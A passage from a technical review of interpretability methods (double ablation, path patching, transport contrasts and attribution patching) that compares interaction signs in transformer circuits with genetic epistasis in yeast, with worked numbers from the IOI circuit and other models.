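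Phenix and colleagues also show that the rules depend on assumptions about side routes. The rule for repression works only if the upstream gene affects the trait exclusively through the downstream one, whereas the rule for activation works only if the upstream gene also affects the trait by a separate route. Suppose that X activates Y and Y produces the trait. If X acts only through Y, deleting X, Y or both gives the same result, so the double mutant cannot be used to tell which gene comes first. If X also contributes to the trait by a separate route, deleting X does more damage than deleting Y, and deleting Y as well adds nothing, so Y is the masked, downstream gene.

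This is why geneticists prefer pairs of mutations with opposite phenotypes. They also want mutations that eliminate a gene's function completely. If a mutation left *FLO11* half active, losing *SFL1* would still increase the remaining activity, and the double mutant might look like neither single mutant.

In a biosynthetic pathway, where enzymes convert one substance into another step by step, the masked gene is instead the downstream one. Yeast uses the *GAL1* enzyme to turn galactose into an intermediate that is toxic in large amounts, and the *GAL7* enzyme to process that intermediate. Deleting *GAL7* poisons cells that are given galactose. Deleting *GAL1* as well prevents the poisoning, because the intermediate never forms, so the double mutant looks like the *GAL1* mutant. A geneticist therefore has to know the kind of pathway before inferring the order of its genes. When Phenix and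 colleagues studied the galactose genes, they inferred the order of the enzymes from growth measurements and the order of the regulators from measurements of gene expression. Using both, they recovered nearly 80% of the known relationships without false positives.

A transformer's layers already give the order of its components, since a component can affect only later ones. Double ablation is instead useful for testing whether the later component depends on the earlier one at all.

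### Classifying interactions by rank

Drees and colleagues avoid choosing a null model by ranking the four phenotypes (wild type, two single mutants and double mutant), treating two as tied if their error ranges overlap. There are 75 possible rankings, which they sort into nine kinds of interaction. The table gives the count of each kind among 1,808 tested interactions affecting yeast invasion, with two of the nine kinds combined in the last row.

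| Kind | What the mutants show | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Noninteractive | At least one mutation has no effect, with or without the other | 443 |
| Additive | The single effects combine in the expected direction | 347 |
| Epistatic | The single mutants differ from the wild type and each other, and the double mutant matches one of them | 271 |
| Conditional | One mutation has an effect only when the other is present | 245 |
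| Suppressive | One mutation's effect disappears when a second mutation, harmless alone, is added | 202 |
| Asynthetic | Both single mutants and the double mutant show the same change | 111 |
| Synthetic | Only the double mutant shows a change | 62 |
| Nonmonotonic | At least one mutation's effect reverses when the other is present | 126 |

An OR gate is synthetic and an AND gate is asynthetic. A dormant backup is conditional, since removing it has an effect only after the primary component has been removed. The classification uses only rank, so it does not change under any strictly increasing change of scale. But it does not account for size, so an "additive" pair may still have a large interaction in logits.

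### The S-Inhibition heads and their inputs

In the IOI circuit, nine heads detect the repeated name and four S-Inhibition heads bring that information to the end of the prompt. If the two groups work in series, ablating one head from each group together should do less damage than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured the interaction for all 36 such pairs on 1,000 prompts. Every interaction is negative, from −0.004 to −0.503 logits, and every confidence interval excludes zero.

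The largest interaction is between S-Inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Their single effects are 1.214 and 1.082 logits, but their joint effect is 1.793, less than the sum of 2.296. Head 5.5 still has an effect of 0.579 after 8.6 is ablated, so the masking is only partial. The ranking scheme would count this pair as additive, because ablating both heads does more damage than ablating either one alone.

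Partial masking is expected if head 5.5 supplies several S-Inhibition heads, because ablating 8.6 blocks only one of 5.5's routes. The four interactions between 5.5 and the S-Inhibition heads sum to −1.013, almost enough to cancel 5.5's whole effect. The same sum for the other heads gives a similar result.

| Head | Role | Effect alone | Sum of interactions with the four S-Inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|
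| 5.5 | Induction | +1.082 | −1.013 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | +0.544 | −0.446 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.451 | −0.495 |
| 6.9 | Induction | +0.443 | −0.520 |
| 5.9 | Induction | +0.380 | −0.402 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | +0.181 | −0.147 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate-token | +0.172 | −0.181 |
| 5.8 | Induction | +0.106 | −0.223 |
| 2.2 | Previous-token | +0.059 | −0.060 |

For every head except 5.8, the interactions cancel between 81% and 117% of the effect. We would expect this if nearly everything these heads contribute to the task passes through the S-Inhibition heads, but it is not proof, because the sum leaves out interactions among three or more heads. Those could be large, and for 5.8 they probably are, unless that head becomes harmful without S-Inhibition. Ablating all four S-Inhibition heads together and then each of the nine would test the idea directly.

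Two components can be both in series and redundant, and their interaction then shows only the net effect. The original account of the greater-than circuit describes GPT-2 small's early MLPs as a chain in which each depends on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not depend on MLP1. In a pure chain, every interaction should be negative. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found this for MLP0, whose interactions with the next three MLPs are −0.286, −0.391 and −0.361. But MLP2 and MLP3 have an interaction of +0.134, although MLP3 is supposed to depend on MLP2. Their redundancy seems to outweigh the dependence. The interaction between MLP1 and MLP3 is only −0.039, which could mean that they are weakly connected or that stronger dependence and redundancy nearly cancel.

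### Harm that depends on another component

All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive interactions, from +0.112 to +0.630 logits, but the heads in these pairs are not backups for each other. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 improves the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when S-Inhibition head 8.6 is also ablated. For negative name mover 11.10, ablating 8.6 reduces the improvement from 0.83 to 0.41. This is probably because the model favours "Mary" less when an S-Inhibition head is ablated, so the negative name movers have less to push down, as happens when the name movers are ablated.

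Losing 8.6 therefore removes about half of 10.7's effect, much as it removes about half of 5.5's. The signs differ only because 5.5 helps and 10.7 harms. If ablating A removes a fraction $f$ of B's effect, then

$$I(A,B) = -f\,E(B),$$

which is negative when B is useful and positive when B is harmful. Serial dependence can produce either sign.

The rule for repression would also put 10.7 in the wrong place. Ablating 8.6 and ablating 10.7 have opposite effects, and ablating 8.6 partly masks the effect of ablating 10.7, as with *FLO11* and *SFL1*. By analogy with the yeast genes, 10.7 should be upstream of 8.6, but it is two layers later. The inference fails because 8.6 directs the attention of the name movers as well as acting through 10.7, so it supports the right answer by one route and helps suppress it by the other.

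### A suppressor in SmolLM2

*Structure is not mechanism* found a more extreme interaction in the open language model SmolLM2-1.7B. The study ablated rows of weights in the layer 7 MLP, where each row computes one coordinate of the MLP's output, and measured the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. Ablating one row at a time raised the loss by 698.9% for r227, 287.2% for r161 and 2.2% for r749.

| Rows ablated together | Sum of single rises | Joint rise | Interaction (percentage points) |
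|---|---|---|---|
| r227 and r161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 |
| r227 and r749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 |
| r161 and r749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 |

Removing r749 almost completely prevents the damage from removing r161. A geneticist would call the removal of r749 a suppressor of the removal of r161. r749 is slightly useful in the intact model but severely harmful when r161 is missing, where ablating it lowers the loss by 285.1 percentage points. No increasing change of scale could create this reversal.

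Even here, the kind of interaction depends on how large a difference must be to count as real. If the 2.2% rise counts as no effect, the pair is suppressive. If the rise counts as real but equal to the joint rise of 2.1%, the pair is epistatic, with r749 masking r161. If the difference between 2.2% and 2.1% also counts as real, both effects reverse and the pair is nonmonotonic.

A programming error could have produced the same numbers. If the code had mistakenly restored r161 before the joint run, only r749 would have been missing, and the loss would have risen by about 2.2%. The researchers repeated all the measurements with independent code that restored the weights from separate copies and rechecked the intact loss each time. Every value was the same, the order of ablation made no difference, and the restored model's loss matched the original to ten significant figures. This makes a coding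 error unlikely, but the finding covers only one pair of rows in one model.

Nobody has explained the interaction. The rows compute separate coordinates of the same MLP's output, so neither receives the other's output, and the interaction must arise later in the computation. Their weights are the most similar of any pair among the layer's 200 largest rows, with a cosine of +0.395, which *Structure is not mechanism* takes to rule out the explanation that the rows have opposite weights and normally cancel. The pattern resembles *GAL1* and *GAL7*, where the product of one step does harm only if the other step is missing. Testing whether something similar happens in SmolLM2 would require intervening on activations in later layers, which the study did not do.

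The three pairs also show that the sign of an interaction can vary within a layer. Row r749 interacts positively with r227 and negatively with r161, in the same MLP and on the same text.

### Subadditive triplets in a single-cell model

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* ablated eight triplets of learned features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells, and measured the resulting changes in features of the model's last layer. For triplets, 94.1% of the joint effects were smaller than the sum of the single effects. The ratio of joint effect to sum averaged about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. From the sign of these interactions, the paper draws the general conclusion that the features are redundant, each carrying a copy of the same information.

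Serial dependence could explain it too. Each triplet took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, and in seven of the eight triplets the features belonged to one biological pathway. A companion paper on the same model, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), describes chains of this form. In one, a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 drives another in layer 5, which drives a cell-division feature in layer 17. Ablating the first feature in such a chain weakens the second before the second is itself ablated. The eighth triplet, which combined DNA damage with cell division, is a poor control because the companion paper finds that these two pathways are also connected.

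The measure can also saturate, because once a later feature has fallen to zero, a further ablation cannot lower it. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activity by a small number of active features. This one keeps the 32 strongest features at each position and sets the rest to zero. Kendiukhov found that in about 80% of the links from an ablated feature to a later one, the later feature decreased.

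The most serious problem may be the effect size, Cohen's $d$, which is a mean change divided by a standard deviation. In the companion paper's procedure, the code tracks the mean and variance of the change across cells, although the paper calls the divisor a pooled standard deviation. Suppose that the divisor is the standard deviation of the change. Let three ablations each change a target by $\mu$ on average, with standard deviation $s$, independently across cells, and let their effects add exactly. The joint change then has mean $3\mu$ but standard deviation $\sqrt{3}\,s$, so

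$$\frac{d_{ABC}}{d_A + d_B + d_C} = \frac{3\mu / (\sqrt{3}\,s)}{3\mu / s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58.$$

For two ablations, the same calculation gives $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. These values are close to the reported 0.59 and 0.74, even though the calculation assumes no interaction. Under the same assumptions, a three-feature effect would count as larger than the sum only if the mean change from the joint ablation exceeded the sum of the mean changes from the single ablations by more than 73%. That could explain why the study found only seven such effects among 5,000. If the divisor was instead the spread of the feature's activation across cells, additive effects would give a ratio near 1 and this objection would fail.

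The formula also sums the absolute values of the single effects, so two ablations that push a target in opposite directions look subadditive even when their effects add exactly.

Some of the subadditivity is probably real. With three equal, independent effects, the third ablation would still increase the joint $d$ by about 0.32 times its own $d$. The reported median contribution of the third feature is below 0.1 in five of the eight triplets, which fits a chain or a floor better, though the third feature may have had little effect on those targets. Recomputing the interactions from the mean changes, without dividing by a standard deviation, would remove the scaling problem but would not distinguish shared information from a chain or a floor.

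### Structures compatible with each sign

The table gives idealised effects for several structures. Real pairs usually fall between these cases or combine them, as the early MLPs do.

| Structure | Effect of A | Effect of B | Joint effect | Interaction | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent components | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Dependence and redundancy that cancel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | MLP1 and MLP3 |
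| Steps in series | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Heads 5.5 and 8.6, in part |
| Parallel inputs that are both necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | AND gate |
| Additive components and a measure that has reached its floor | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Geneformer features |
| Loss of B suppresses the loss of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Rows r161 and r749 |
| Redundant components or a backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Name movers and backups, in part |
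| Additive components and a measure that ignores the first loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Accuracy with a wide margin |
| B represses A from upstream | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 | *FLO11* and *SFL1* |
| B opposes A's contribution from downstream | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 | Heads 8.6 and 10.7, in part |

The single and joint effects can distinguish some structures whose interactions have the same sign. Suppression differs from serial dependence because one of its single effects is zero, and a harmful component differs from a backup because removing it improves the intact model. But a chain, an AND gate and a measure at its floor all give two single effects of 1 and a joint effect of 1. A measure that can fall further would show whether the floor caused this result. To distinguish a chain from an AND gate, a researcher can ablate the earlier component and record the later one's output. This output changes in a chain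 but not in an AND gate with parallel inputs, and in a chain, restoring the original output also restores the behaviour.

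## Path patching: testing one route between two components

Double ablation can suggest that one component depends on another, but it doesn't show the route between them. An S-Inhibition head might change a name mover's attention directly or through a third head. Path patching tests these routes separately by replacing a component's output only in the input to one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the IOI circuit, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes through a network.

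The receiver is usually one input of an attention head. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far, and the match between the query and each key sets its attention weights. It also computes a value at each of those positions, which is the information it copies to the current position. A route into the query can therefore change where the head attends, and a route into the values can change what it copies.

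### The four runs

In this example, the sender is S-Inhibition head 7.9 and the receiver is the query of name mover 9.9 at the end of the prompt. The clean prompt is the usual sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the output of 7.9.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, with 7.9's corrupted output inserted and every other head frozen at its clean output. The MLPs and layer norms recompute. Save the query that 9.9 computes.
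4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, replacing only 9.9's query with the saved one. Head 7.9 is back at its clean output, and everything after 9.9 recomputes.

The effect of the route is the fall in logit difference between the first run and the fourth.

Freezing matters in the third run because layer 8 lies between the two heads. Head 7.9's output also reaches 8.6 and 8.10, which write to the stream that 9.9 uses to compute its query. If those heads recomputed their outputs, the saved query would include 7.9's effect through them. The MLPs are not frozen, so a "direct" route here means one that passes through no other attention head. With 8.6 as the sender, freezing would not change 9.9's query, because there are no attention heads between layers 8 and 9.

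Wang and colleagues tried every head as the sender, with the name movers' queries as the receivers. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 produced a large fall. Patching all four routes at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so these four were named S-Inhibition heads. The researchers then used the S-Inhibition heads' values as receivers and found duplicate-token and induction heads. They next used the induction heads' keys as receivers and found the previous-token heads.

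Two routes between the same heads can have opposite effects. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model through the S-Inhibition heads' values but have the opposite effect through the keys. Ablating either duplicate-token head would measure only its net effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a related method that separates such routes by freezing the attention weights, so that a change can travel only through the values.

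The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how ACDC, an automated search, repeats this test across a whole network. Working backwards from the output, ACDC patches each connection, discards those whose effect is below a threshold, and tests the inputs to the ones it kept. This takes many runs, so later methods estimate the effects from gradients. ACDC is also a greedy search, so OR gates can make its results unstable.

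### What freezing separates

When the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures the sender's direct effect, which reaches the logits only through the sender's own term in the sum, the MLPs and the final layer norm. Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stand out on this test because patching any of them causes a large drop. Ordinary noising, which also lets the outputs of later heads change, underestimates the effect of 9.9 and makes 9.6 look harmful. A search based on it could have missed the heads from which Wang and colleagues traced the rest of the circuit.

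Heimersheim and Nanda give another case that patching whole components cannot resolve. In one circuit, A affects the output only through B. In another, A affects the output directly, and B also receives A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A and B separately can give the same results for both circuits, but only the second has a direct route from A to the output.

A near-zero result can also be informative. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied how wrong labels on the examples in a prompt mislead the model Pythia-1B. The two attention heads that contributed most to the error are in layers 10 and 11, and path patching attributed only 1.6% mediation to the route between them. The paper takes this as a sign that they work in parallel. Because the layers are adjacent, the earlier head could not be influencing the later one through another attention head. The two heads could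 still back each other up, which only ablating both together would test.

Freezing doesn't block all compensation, because the heads after the receiver recompute in the fourth run. If a corrupted query makes head 9.9 write less in favour of "Mary", negative name mover 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less, and the logit difference falls by less than 9.9's own contribution does. Only a test of the direct route to the logits holds every later head fixed.

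### The cost of leaving everything else intact

Path patching measures a route's effect only against the clean run, so it has the same weakness as a single ablation. The backup name movers' direct effects were too small to draw attention until Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers and repeated the path patching.

Routes can also interact with each other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose skip connections carry the input past each layer:

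$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own copy makes it possible to corrupt one path alone:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Suppose that $f_0(x) = x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 6. Corrupting either $x_2$ or $x_3$, the path through both layers, lowers the output to 3, and corrupting both lowers it to 2. Each path has an effect of 3 on its own, and their joint effect is 4, so their interaction is 4 − (3 + 3) = −2. Once $x_2$ is corrupted, the path through both layers has an effect of 1 instead of 3.

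Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mostly run the test in reverse, corrupting every path except the ones they believe matter. They applied it to induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated phrase will continue as it did before, using a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs. An explanation scores 0% if it does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant, and 100% if the patched model has the same loss as the original on every token. The simplest account of induction scored 28.2%. Adding more paths raised this to 73.5%, partly because one of the heads also favoured tokens that had appeared before.

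A hypothesis can get a perfect score even if its list of paths is incomplete. If five identical components determine an answer by majority vote, any three of them can reproduce it, so a hypothesis can omit the other two and still get a perfect score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe their score as a measure of sufficiency.

Path patching also traces a route without identifying the information it carries. Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that invert one signal or both. They used ordinary patching because the backup and negative heads depend on earlier heads in their own groups, and path patching ignores such interactions. The logit difference began at 3.55 and fell by 4.54 with the position signal inverted,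 by 1.78 with the name signal inverted, and by 6.71 with both. The combined drop is only 0.39 larger than the sum of the separate drops, so the two signals' effects nearly add even when every later head can respond.

### Why a cell has no equivalent

A double mutant loses all the functions of two genes. The closest genetic counterpart to patching a route is an edgetic mutation, which damages the part of a protein that binds one partner but leaves its other contacts mostly intact. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in human genetic diseases* notes that such a mutation may produce only some of the traits associated with losing the gene's function. *A quantitative comparison of the deleteriousness of missense and nonsense mutations* contrasts edgetic mutations with quasi-null ones, in which the protein loses all its contacts, as it would in a knockout.

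But a geneticist cannot freeze the rest of a cell. After an edgetic mutation, the partner protein behaves differently and other proteins respond to it, so the phenotype reflects the total effect of losing the contact.

Causal inference has a related obstacle called a recanting witness. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* explains that if a variable lies both on the path of interest and on a route around it, ordinary experiments cannot isolate the effect of that path. The variable would need its changed value for one route and its original value for the other, but in a patient or a cell it can have only one value at a time. With a neural network, a researcher can rerun the computation and supply both values, one to each route.

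### States that single patches never reach

A circuit diagram combines many separate measurements. Anyone who uses it to predict the result of a new intervention assumes that each measured effect would stay the same if another part of the network changed. Kadu and colleagues work out when patching one site at a time could show this assumption to be wrong.

Let component A feed component B, and let the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarise their outputs. Suppose that the connection is affine, so B recomputes to $b = ma + c$ whenever A changes. Patching A then moves the pair along the line $b = ma + c$. Patching B leaves A at its clean value $a_0$, so the pair moves along the line $a = a_0$. The lines cross at the clean state, and single patches never leave them. The following interaction is zero on both:

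$$g(a,b) = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

For example, let $a_0 = 1$ and $b = 2a$, so that B's clean value is 2 and $g = (a-1)(b-2a)$. If a researcher patches only A, setting it to 0, B recomputes to 0 and the second factor makes $g$ zero. If the researcher patches only B, to any value, the first factor makes $g$ zero. But if the researcher sets A to 0 and holds B at 2, $g$ equals −2. Two accounts of the model that differ only by $g$ therefore predict the same logits when either component is patched alone, but their predictions differ by 2 logits when A is set to 0 and B is held at 2.

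Path patching from A to B doesn't avoid the problem, because A is clean again in the fourth run and the pair stays on the line $a = a_0$. Path patching from A directly to the logits moves the pair off both lines, because it changes A while holding B at its clean output.

Suppose the true logit difference is a cubic polynomial in $a$ and $b$, which has ten coefficients. A cubic that is zero on both lines must contain both factors of $g$, so it has the form $g(a,b)\,(p + qa + rb)$. Single patches therefore leave three of the ten dimensions undetermined, corresponding to the free numbers $p$, $q$ and $r$.

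Each of the $k$ components gives one line, along which the polynomial reduces to a cubic in one variable with four coefficients. The lines all pass through the clean state, where the cubics must agree. This imposes $k - 1$ constraints on the $4k$ coefficients, so single patches determine $3k + 1$ of the polynomial's $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients.

| Components | Coefficients | Determined by single patches | Undetermined |
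|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30.0%) |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 (50.0%) |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 (62.9%) |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 (71.4%) |

These figures depend on the connections being affine. If a connection is nonlinear, patching A traces a curve, and fewer polynomials are zero everywhere on it. For the layer-norm connections that Kadu and colleagues analysed, the simplest hidden interaction has degree five, so single patches detect every interaction in the cubic class. For a softmax over two inputs, single patches detect polynomial interactions of every degree.

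In real models the recomputed outputs scatter around a line, which is why Kadu and colleagues found weak evidence about $g$ in their 185 runs rather than none. They also compared $g$ with random cubic terms to check whether it was unusual. In 180 of the runs, moving from single to joint patches increased the mean square of $g$ by a larger factor than it did for 95% of the random terms.

The range of the patches can distort this comparison. The single patches extended beyond the clean and replacement outputs on either side by up to half the distance between them. When the joint patches used only the replacement outputs, 105 of the 185 runs appeared to contain an interaction that joint patching constrained less well than single patching. Giving both designs the same range reduced the number to nine.

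### The transport contrast

The direct remedy is to run the missing combinations. Write $Y(u,v)$ for the logit difference with A's output set to $u$ and B's output forced to $v$, with 0 standing for a component's clean output. Kadu and colleagues define the four-point transport contrast as

$$T(u,v) = \big[Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\big] - \big[Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect with A clean. If $T$ is zero, the effect measured with A clean is the same after A has changed. In the hypothetical values below, A is an S-Inhibition head and B is a name mover.

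| S-Inhibition head | Name mover | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3.0 |
| Clean | Replaced | 2.0 |
| Changed | Held at its clean output | 2.5 |
| Changed | Replaced | 1.6 |
| Changed | Free to respond | 1.9 |

Replacing the name mover's output lowers the logit difference by 1.0 when the S-Inhibition head is clean and by 0.9 when it has changed, so $T$ is +0.1. An ordinary double ablation would use the last row in place of the third, because the name mover recomputes when only the S-Inhibition head is ablated. If $v_u$ is the output that B recomputes to, the ordinary interaction is

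$$I(A,B) = -T(u,v) + \big[Y(u,v_u) - Y(u,0)\big].$$

Here it is −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7. The transport contrast leaves out the bracket, which is the damage A does by changing B. Similarly, the contrast can be small even though S-Inhibition and induction heads interact by up to half a logit, because later heads could also respond when those interactions were measured.

Kadu and colleagues tested all twelve pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a name mover in the IOI circuit on three prompts. They kept 31 of the 36 runs, each with 256 combinations of outputs. The median root mean square of $T$ was 2.62% as a share of the name mover's typical effect, and 0.007 in logits. Exceptions reached about 0.30 logits, close to a name mover's median typical effect of 0.32.

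Predictions of these contrasts from single patches were very inaccurate. In one split of the data, a cubic model fitted to the single patches had a median error of 7.45 logits, while predicting zero had an error of 0.010. The researchers therefore had to run the joint interventions to establish that the two heads' effects are nearly additive.

The preregistered repeat met a fairly loose criterion. The contrast had to stay below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, including the extrapolated outputs. That range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so a contrast of 6% of the typical effect could have passed.

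The result is exploratory because the comparison with heads outside the circuit could not be completed as planned. In 157 of the 268 runs on these control heads, the contrast was less than ten times the numerical noise, too small to measure reliably under the registered rule. The control heads are also in layers 0 to 3, while the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so even a clear difference might have reflected depth rather than role.

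## Attribution patching: gradients in place of interventions

Patching every component takes a run for each one, which soon requires too much compute. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch in Chinchilla 70B, a large DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once. Neel Nanda proposed it for language models in 2022, though researchers had earlier used similar formulas to prune networks. Because it estimates the effect of patching each component alone, even a perfect estimate would leave out anything that single patches miss.

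### One backward pass for every component

Let $a_c$ be a component's output on the clean prompt and $a_x$ its output on the corrupted one. Let $v(a)$ be the behaviour measure on the clean prompt when the component's output is set to $a$ and everything after it recomputes. The effect of noising is $v(a_c) - v(a_x)$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces $v$ with its tangent at the clean output, which gives

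$$E \approx (a_c - a_x)^\top \nabla v(a_c).$$

The gradient $\nabla v(a_c)$ contains the slope of the behaviour measure with respect to each number in the component's output. If the output is a single number with a clean value of 3 and a corrupted value of 1, and the slope is 0.4 logits per unit, the estimated effect is $0.4 \times (3 - 1) = 0.8$ logits.

A forward pass on each prompt gives the output of every component. One backward pass from the clean run gives every gradient, because backpropagation computes them all on its way from the logits to the input. Attribution patching therefore takes three passes per prompt pair, however many components there are.

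Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, which gives a linear estimate of the effect that path patching measures for that connection. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections when the nodes are heads and MLPs, and the same three passes are enough to score all of them.

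### The missing cross term

Suppose that components A and B work in parallel, so that neither changes the other's output. Write $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ for the changes that patching makes to their outputs, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $v$. To second order, the joint effect is

$$E(AB) \approx -g_A^\top \delta_A - g_B^\top \delta_B - \tfrac12 \delta_A^\top H_{AA}\delta_A - \tfrac12 \delta_B^\top H_{BB}\delta_B - \delta_A^\top H_{AB}\,\delta_B,$$

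where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two gradients. The single effects account for every term except the last, so

$$I(A,B) \approx -\delta_A^\top H_{AB}\,\delta_B.$$

The interaction is a cross term in the expansion, much like the curvature term that bounded INT. Attribution patching keeps only the constant and linear terms, so adding the scores of several components predicts no interaction between them, even when they do interact.

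Adding the scores of components in series can give the wrong total even when every step is linear. If A affects the output only through B, A's gradient already includes the route through B. Adding B's score counts that route twice, although patching both components does no more damage than patching B alone.

The OR and AND gates have smooth versions, in which $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the inputs are present and 0 when they are ablated. OR is $f = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$, with slope $1-b$ with respect to $a$. AND is $f = ab$, with slope $b$. In the intact state, $a = b = 1$, so the slope is 0 for OR and 1 for AND.

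| Gate | Exact single effects | Gradient scores | Averaged gradients | Exact joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| AND | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |

Each function is linear in each input separately, so the gradient scores equal the exact single effects. A better approximation would therefore still give zeros for OR. The cross derivative is −1 for OR and +1 for AND and gives the correct interactions of +1 and −1 respectively, but first-order scores don't use it.

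Gradient averaging moves both inputs together from 1 to 0 and averages the slope along the way. When both inputs equal $t$, the slope is $1-t$ for OR and $t$ for AND, so both average ½. Both inputs to the OR gate now get nonzero scores, and the scores add up to the joint effect, but they are the same for both gates. Keeping the slopes at the two ends separate would distinguish the gates, because the OR slope is 0 at the intact end and 1 at the ablated end, while the AND slope is 1 at the intact end and 0 at the ablated end.

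### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

Attribution patching can also misestimate the effect of a single patch. Kramár and colleagues studied two causes of false negatives, which are components with large patching effects but small attribution scores. They were less worried about false positives, because a researcher can check the highest-scoring components by patching them.

One cause is saturated attention. The softmax that produces a head's attention weights is nearly flat when one token receives almost all the weight. For example, if the first of two tokens has an attention score 6 higher than the second, its weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If a patch to the key lowers that difference by 8, the gradient estimate is a fall in weight of 0.02, but the actual fall is 0.88, to 0.12.

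AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching, includes a query-key correction for this. It computes the new attention weights exactly, by combining the corrupted query with the clean keys or the clean query with the corrupted keys. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them, so it approximates only the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

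The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 0.8 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part as 1.0, the score is zero. GradDrop, the other correction in AtP\*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking gradients through that layer each time. It then sums the absolute scores and divides by one less than the number of layers. With the later layer blocked, the head's score is 1.0. In a 12-layer model where every other estimate is zero, the final score is $1.0/11 = 0.09$, which is still too low but no longer zero.

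GradDrop can also help a little with self-repair. If a later layer compensates for a head, blocking that layer removes the compensation from one of the averaged scores. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that single patches understate the effects of such heads, but they still judge AtP\* by how well it finds components with large single-patch effects. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found these components with far fewer runs than the alternatives, and AtP\* missed fewer of them than plain attribution patching did.

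Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the remaining error to the curvature of the whole network after the patch. For MLP neurons, this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ for each component, which takes one more backward pass. A multi-step version divides the patch into smaller steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

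| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M the patch moves the activations so far that one step overshoots. On factual recall, more steps barely help, so something other than the step size probably causes the error. The correction matters most for components near the edge of a circuit. Head 4.11 of the IOI circuit ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raises it to 12th.

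A large second-order term relative to the first-order score also suggests that the first-order score may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang recommend computing first-order scores for all components and correcting only those where this ratio is high. On the GPT-2 IOI task, this gave 97% of the full correction's benefit with 28% of its computation.

The correction uses $H_{AA}$ and $H_{BB}$ but not $H_{AB}$, so it does not recover the interaction between components. Ranking components by their single effects does not require $H_{AB}$. In both gates, $f$ is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed, so the correction is zero and the OR inputs keep their scores of zero.

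### What moves along the path

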